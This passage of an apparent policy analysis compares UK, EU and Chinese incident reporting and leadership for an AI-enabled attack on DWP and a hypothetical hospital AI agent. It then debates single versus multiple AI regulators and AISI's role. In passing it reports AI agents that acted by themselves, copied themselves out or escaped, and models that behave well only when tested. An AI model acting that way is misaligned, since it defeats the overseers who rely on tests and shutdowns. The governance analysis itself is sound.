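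The government says AI tools enabled the attack. Burnham told the Liaison Committee on Monday that the attack's speed and nature indicated this, then said the government was confirming it. Work and Pensions Secretary Pat McFadden told the Commons much the same. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) notes that nobody explained whether human hackers had used AI or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself. The government also did not name the agency that made the assessment. Two senior ministers are unlikely to have invented the claim, but outsiders cannot check it.

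Universal Credit, the department's main online benefits service, came back online on 2 December, while pensions and disability payments were still offline, according to the news coverage collected in Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*. Narayan said the same day it was unknown whether a state was responsible. On 3 December the department told the UK Parliament, in *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), that it had not estimated the cost.

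It therefore took about two days to establish that somebody had deliberately attacked the department, and four to say publicly that AI was involved. A single day of uncertainty in the hospital case is, if anything, optimistic. The DWP's services still had a leader during the delay, because the department was restoring its own systems and its secretary of state answered for them. Regular payments continued throughout.

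It was less clear who was responsible for the AI side of the incident. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, an expert-led review of the lessons and a rapid check of every department's defences. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention a role for AISI in any of them. If the attackers used a commercial model, its developer may have records of what they asked it to do, and AISI's contacts would be the obvious way to get those records.

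### Britain's 24-hour duty is not yet law

Current regulations give a hospital trust up to 72 hours to report a serious incident to its regulator. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require a first report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. The health department would hear about 14 failing hospitals much sooner than that, so the reports would be more useful to a fifteenth hospital that has the same AI agent and has not yet noticed a problem. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that the bill would also require technology providers to tell customers about significant incidents.

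The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and on 30 November Burnham was still promising to pass the bill, which had been in development for more than five years. Two weeks earlier, the Lords' National Resilience Committee had complained that the bill fell short of the security standards the country needs, according to Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026). Even if the bill had been in force, its reporting duty would not have covered the DWP, because it leaves out the government's own services.

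Under the bill, an organisation judges an incident mainly by its effects, such as how many people it affects and for how long. A hospital can therefore report an incident before it knows the cause. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, warned Parliament in January that this approach could lead officials to file a new kind of AI failure as an ordinary outage and miss the pattern when it happened again. The bill as it then stood also gave AISI no right to the reports.

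The UK government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later regulations will set out the details after consultation with industry, so the amendment would have had no practical effect this winter.

PauseAI UK thought the bill's most important weakness was that it did not require organisations to have a way of disabling an AI system, or a fallback for when they disabled it. A hospital whose staff no longer know how to schedule operations on paper has a strong reason to leave a misbehaving agent running.

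Ministers have no ordinary power to make the developer switch the model off. They could try temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which they did not use even during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the appendices to the UK Government's *The Amber Book*, the lead department drafts such regulations while the Cabinet Office coordinates, so a dispute over who leads would also delay the shutdown order. An American developer might also question whether it had to obey.

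### Europe has two sets of reports

If the 14 hospitals were in France, Belgium and Germany, each national government would lead the response in its own country, because health care is mainly a national responsibility in the EU. Reports about the incident would travel along two separate routes.

The hospitals report under NIS2, the EU's main cyber security law, which member states implement through national legislation. A hospital must send its national cyber authority or incident response team an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The early warning must indicate whether the hospital suspects a malicious act. The hospital can say it doesn't know yet, but that does little to help the authority decide whom to call.

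The model's developer reports to the AI Office. For companies that have signed the Code of Practice, the deadline depends on the harm:

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
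| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The hospitals deal with the supplier and may not know whose model the agent uses, so the developer might not hear until Tuesday or Wednesday. It could then dispute the incident's category. If the hospitals recover their records within the week, the disruption was arguably not irreversible, and the deadline could move from two days to five or 15. A developer that has not signed the Code has only the AI Act's general duty to report "without undue delay".

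NIS2 does not require the national authorities to pass the hospitals' reports to the AI Office. The AI Office has the most power over the model, but it could therefore be among the last to receive a formal report, although it would presumably learn of the incident from the news.

Two arrangements bring the governments together. EU-CyCLONe is a network of national cyber crisis authorities, with ENISA as its secretariat. Above it, the Integrated Political Crisis Response lets the country holding the rotating presidency of the Council (Ireland in late 2026) call a meeting of the affected governments and EU institutions. Both arrangements help people share information and agree on a plan, but neither includes the power to take over a hospital or give an order to a company.

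Uncertainty about the cause also makes it harder for the Commission to use its urgent power to keep a model off the market, because that power requires an initial finding that the developer broke the AI Act. If a criminal used a stolen password, the developer may have done nothing wrong. If the evidence points to a hostile state, national intelligence services will lead the investigation and may tell the AI Office very little.

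### China asks for the first report within hours

For the Chinese version, the agent runs on a Chinese model and the hospitals are in Sichuan, Hubei and Guangdong. The CAC's rules on reporting cyber security incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines for incidents above the lowest grade of seriousness:

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | The authority for their sector and the police | 1 hour |
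| Central Party and state bodies, and organisations they run | Their own department's cyber security office | 2 hours |
| Other network operators | The provincial CAC office | 4 hours |

In the most serious cases, a sector authority then has half an hour to inform the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of Public Security. A provincial CAC office has one hour to inform the national CAC.

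The rules handle incidents of unknown cause better than their European equivalents. They cover attacks, software faults and human error, and a hospital that doesn't yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and add the cause later. Their weakness is that the hospital has to grade the incident itself. A manager who fears blame could rate it too low to report, though the rules also provide for milder treatment of organisations that took proper precautions and reported on time.

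The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would most likely take charge at first. Under the 2017 national plan for cyber incidents, it coordinates the response, and China's leadership can set up a national headquarters for the most serious cases. The health authorities would look after the patients.

The Party and the State Council added AI safety to the general National Emergency Response Plan when they revised it in February 2025. Officials therefore have to prepare for AI incidents, but there is no sign that the plan puts any one ministry in command of them. China's emergency system divides events into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and "social security" incidents, a category that includes crime and terrorism. An incident caused by a faulty AI agent would probably count as an accident and bring in the Ministry of Emergency Management, while one caused by an agent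 under a criminal's control would probably fall to the police. Even if the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took charge at first, another ministry could therefore have a good claim to replace it within hours.

The category also affects the authorities' power to shut down a service or network. The CAC can order the provider of a public AI service to suspend it, but a tool that only hospital staff use may fall outside the rules for public services. The Cybersecurity Law allows the authorities, with the State Council's approval, to restrict network communications in an area during a major social security incident. A software fault would not obviously qualify, and cutting off a hospital's network would also harm its patients. In practice, a Chinese developer would probably obey a telephone call from the CAC without checking its legal basis.

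### Stopping the agent before anyone knows the cause

All three systems can start helping the hospitals on Monday morning. They are much less ready to deal with the agent, because the responsible body depends on what the investigators find:

| | If a criminal controlled the agent | If the agent acted by itself |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The police; the Home Office leads if it was terrorism | No designated lead; the Cabinet Office fills in |
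| EU | National police and cyber agencies | The AI Office for the model; national regulators for most products built on it |
| China | The Ministry of Public Security | Probably the CAC, though the emergency ministry could claim it as an accident |

Some decisions should be made before anyone knows whether a criminal controls the agent. The developer can suspend the supplier's account in minutes, which stops the agent either way, unless it has already copied itself elsewhere. If the suspicion is wrong, the 14 hospitals would have spent the day working on paper anyway. Taking the whole model offline is a much harder decision, because other hospitals may depend on it for work that is going well.

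The CAC could probably get the account suspended on Monday. A British minister would have to ask the developer to suspend it. The Commission would in effect have to ask too, until it had grounds to think that the company had broken the law. The developer might well agree, but its lawyers would know that a quick suspension could look like an admission that the model was at fault.

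## Whether one responsible body or several leaves fewer gaps

In the hospital example, every government knew who would keep the wards running, but responsibility for the AI agent depended on whether a criminal or a malfunction had caused the incident, which investigators could not establish until Tuesday. A single AI authority would be responsible from 6 a.m. on Monday in either case, and would clearly be accountable if the agent was still cancelling operations on Wednesday.

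### The argument for a single owner

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, wants Britain to create such a body. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 after an inquiry of more than a year, found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but that nobody coordinates them. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 British regulators with responsibilities for AI, none of which works on AI alone.

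One of the committee's examples is software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Suppose a warehouse company punishes a worker because of such a flag. The equality regulator could ask whether the software discriminates, and the Information Commissioner's Office could ask how the company used the worker's data. Neither can test the underlying model before its developer sells it, and the developer's contract may have passed legal liability to the warehouse company. If the same fault affects 400 other employers, each regulator may see only a few complaints and miss the pattern.

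The committee's proposed regulator would be the central contact for such complaints. It would also monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish companies that break the rules, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, adds that the regulator could take systems off the market, and that high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The committee also wants Parliament to ban the development of any of the most powerful systems that risk very serious and widespread harm, including those able to evade human control. The ban would be the first British law to address loss of control.

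A single regulator could also pool scarce experts. The Tony Blair Institute notes that many existing regulators lack money, powers and technical knowledge of AI. A team that examined both a bank's chatbot and a hospital's could recognise in one a fault it had already seen in the other.

The proposal may be too broad, because the same body would handle facial recognition in shops, benefit fraud software and superintelligence.

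Complaints about the first two would arrive every day, while a dangerous frontier model might appear twice a year. China's CAC has struggled with the number of filings, and the EU's AI Office now has to check chatbot labels as well as frontier models. A British regulator would need a separate frontier team with its own budget, because otherwise its best people would probably end up handling the daily complaints.

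The government's reply was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 17 November, when ten campaigners and experts complained to Burnham in a letter. They want an independent regulator and a law without exemptions. Such a law would presumably rule out anything like the EU's national security exclusion. The letter went online on 1 December as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

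### The argument for several

UK ministers have defended leaving AI to existing regulators, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology whose dangers depend on how people use it. If a model invents a fact, the error might only spoil a school essay, but in medical use it could kill a patient. The medical regulator already knows which doses are dangerous, whereas a new AI regulator would have to learn this, along with the equivalent for banking, aviation and every other sector.

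Earlier inquiries also favoured working through existing regulators. IT Pro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* reports that one inquiry, on AI in public services, concluded that every regulator should adapt to AI in its own sector. In May 2024 the Commons science committee still supported this approach, but it told the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if those regulators lacked powers, according to Wired-Gov.

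Dividing responsibility by sector leaves a gap where no sector's regulator is responsible. In an exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough. The minister pointed to the rules that apply where AI is used, and to new powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to control unregulated chatbots. Those powers are useful, but ministers needed them because some chatbots had no regulator.

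A different argument for having several bodies is that one may catch what another misses. The political scientist Martin Landau made it in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), when administrative reformers treated duplication as waste. Landau borrowed the idea from engineering. If a car has two separate braking circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. With a third circuit, all three fail together one time in a thousand.

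Landau's argument for redundancy gives little support to Britain's use of 13 regulators, because redundancy requires at least two bodies to examine the same thing, and most of these regulators divide the work. The medical regulator will not notice a mistake by the financial regulator, since the two never examine the same product.

### When a second inspector helps

Suppose 100 dangerous models come up for release, and an inspector misses 20 of them. A second inspector, equally good, examines the same models. The share that both miss is:

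p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each inspector's miss rate, 0.2, and r is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the inspectors always make the same ones.

| Out of 100 dangerous models | Independent errors (r = 0) | Partly shared errors (r = 0.5) | Identical errors (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inspectors miss | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Only one inspector catches | 32 | 16 | 0 |
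| Both inspectors catch | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| Released, if either inspector can stop a model | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Released, if both must agree to stop it | 36 | 28 | 20 |

If the two inspectors' errors are independent, adding the second cuts the number of dangerous releases from 20 to 4. Much of that benefit disappears if both use the same tests or rely on the same documents.

In the last row, both inspectors have to agree before anyone can stop a model. Adding the second inspector then makes the public less safe, because 36 dangerous models get through instead of 20. A committee of ministries that acts only by consensus has the same problem.

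Letting either inspector stop a release also holds up more safe models. If each wrongly objects to 10 of every 100 safe models, and their errors are independent, together they will hold up 19. Companies would have good reason to complain, and somebody would need the authority to settle disagreements quickly.

Each inspector may also work less carefully because they expect the other to find the problem. If each missed 45 models out of 100 instead of 20, then even if their errors were independent, the two together would miss about 20, as many as one careful inspector would miss alone.

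When Europe's national privacy authorities responded to DeepSeek R1, they missed nearly the same risks because they were all examining the app. Another privacy authority doing the same would not have discovered what criminals could do with the downloaded model.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, are a better example of useful overlap. According to Asia Society, the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publishing its evaluations. AISI went on publishing its own results that summer, so the public still had one of the two sources. But both bodies depend on the same few American companies for early access to models, and both could misjudge a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them. Neither can stop a release, so a second warning adds little if the company has decided to ignore the first.

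China also has a lot of overlap, but of a different kind. Asia Society describes its AI governance as "fragmented by design", with agencies that check one another's authority. This may stop any one agency from becoming too powerful, but it does not mean that several agencies assess whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. No Chinese body has a published duty to do so.

### Promoting AI and restraining it

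Merging several bodies into one can hide the conflict between promoting AI and restraining it. The head of a body that has to do both may quietly settle the conflict in favour of promoting it. If each duty belonged to a separate body, the two would have to argue it out, and a minister or a parliament might hear about the disagreement.

The US Atomic Energy Commission is a precedent for a single responsible body. It had to both promote nuclear power and license reactors. Critics thought that the promotion weakened the licensing, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs. Asia Society cites the commission and the later Nuclear Regulatory Commission as examples of institutions built for a new technology.

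All three jurisdictions have recombined the jobs of promoting and overseeing technology when it comes to AI. In Britain, Narayan was "Minister for AI Opportunities" when he gave evidence in February for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), and his department also ran AISI. His title no longer includes "opportunities", but one of his two departments is the business department. The EU's AI Office supervises developers and has an innovation policy unit. In China, the NDRC coordinates AI policy while leading the campaign to spread AI through the economy.

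A new single regulator would avoid the conflict only if Parliament kept promotion out of its duties. Its officials would then take the blame for accidents but get no credit for useful products, which would give them a reason to refuse too much. In 2024 the US Congress responded to this complaint about nuclear power by telling the nuclear regulator not to limit the technology's benefits unnecessarily. The Joint Committee tries to address the problem by asking for lighter rules for low-risk systems. That is sensible for a shopping assistant but gives little guidance on a frontier model that is both very useful and dangerous.

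### An owner without staff or access

A new name and a clear mandate would not give a body experts or access to models either. Britain has the experts but no guaranteed access. In May 2024, MPs found that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release, despite an agreement at the previous November's summit. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the MPs asked the next government to identify those companies. More than two years later, when AISI had a new name, a new department and many more staff, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI having tested it.

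*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI as highly effective but warns that the early access its work depends on has been under threat. By 11 October, the White House had reversed its decision to block British testers, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Even a British regulator with strong powers over Anthropic could not have overruled the White House.

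The EU's AI Office has a legal right to test models but too few specialists to make full use of it. The Cyberspace Administration of China can demand access to any public chatbot, but judging chatbots' political answers has not prepared its officials to assess a protocol for making a virus.

Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs Britain's equality regulator, told the Joint Committee in February that resources were the greatest hurdle in regulating AI. Her organisation's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said amounted to a 35 percent cut, as Computer Weekly reports. AISI received seven times that sum, £120 million, in the October Budget, though this may cover more than one year. If Parliament created an AI regulator by combining the small AI teams of 13 bodies, the new regulator could start short of staff, and those bodies would lose the people who understand AI in their sectors.

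Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a compromise in which a central body with legal authority would bring the sector regulators together, check that they had enough resources and fill the gaps between them. The medical regulator, for example, could keep its experts. However, the central body would need the power to take cases itself, or it would only take part in the regulators' discussions.

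### Should the tester also be the enforcer?

At an event in Parliament on 7 September, researchers and lawmakers asked for a "statutory footing" for AISI and licences for advanced AI, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026). A statutory footing could mean that Parliament protects AISI's independence and its right to publish, or gives it a right to test models. It could also mean letting AISI fine companies and block releases, which would turn it into a regulator.

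The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the missing right of access and the missing power to halt a model as separate gaps, so Parliament could give the right of access to AISI and the power to halt a model to another body.

The case for keeping AISI out of enforcement is that companies may tell a tester things they would hide from an inspector. If AISI could have fined Anthropic for the weaknesses it pointed out in 2025, Anthropic's lawyers might have advised it to leave the testers to find them. Narayan told the Commons in May that AISI was one of the only laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026). That was before the trouble over Mythos 5.1, but it is still an impressive record for a body without legal powers.

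American aviation separates the two jobs for this reason. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the aviation regulator, which can suspend their licences, so since 1976 they have been able to report them in confidence to the space agency NASA.

There is also evidence that the threat of punishment gets companies to disclose information. The EU's AI Office used its legal powers because OpenAI and Anthropic had not volunteered enough about their escaped agents. A company that cooperates voluntarily can limit what the public learns. At the November hearing, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. A tester with a legal right to publish would be in a stronger position, though some redactions may protect genuine secrets.

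Chinese developers cooperate with the CAC's tests because they cannot launch a public chatbot otherwise. Those tests cover the chatbot's answers, which are hard to hide. The CAC has weaker oversight of training data, which developers can conceal more easily. An enforcer can therefore get good access to whatever it knows to ask for, but developers may tell a trusted tester about problems it did not know existed.

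On balance this favours giving AISI a legal right to test models and leaving fines and bans to another body. It would be hard to decide which weaknesses AISI should report to that body. Companies would treat AISI as part of the regulator if it reported every weakness, but if it reported none, Britain would have the problem that Asia Society finds in Washington and Beijing, where the people who can evaluate models work in different places from those who can act on the results.

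A deadline could help. AISI could keep a weakness confidential while the company fixed it, and report it to the regulator if it was not fixed within, say, 30 days. The deadline might have to be only hours for a flaw that could help someone make a pathogen. Companies would still have a reason to be open with AISI, because a problem they fixed promptly would not lead to a fine.

One of the four principles Burnham gave the Liaison Committee on 30 November was a more intrusive measure, independent verification by experts who might work inside the AI laboratories. They could see models that a company never releases, which neither AISI's present agreements nor the CAC's filings reliably cover. But they would spend every day with the people they were checking, and might come to share the company's view of acceptable risk. It would therefore matter a great deal who paid them, how long they stayed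 at one company and whether they could warn the regulator directly.
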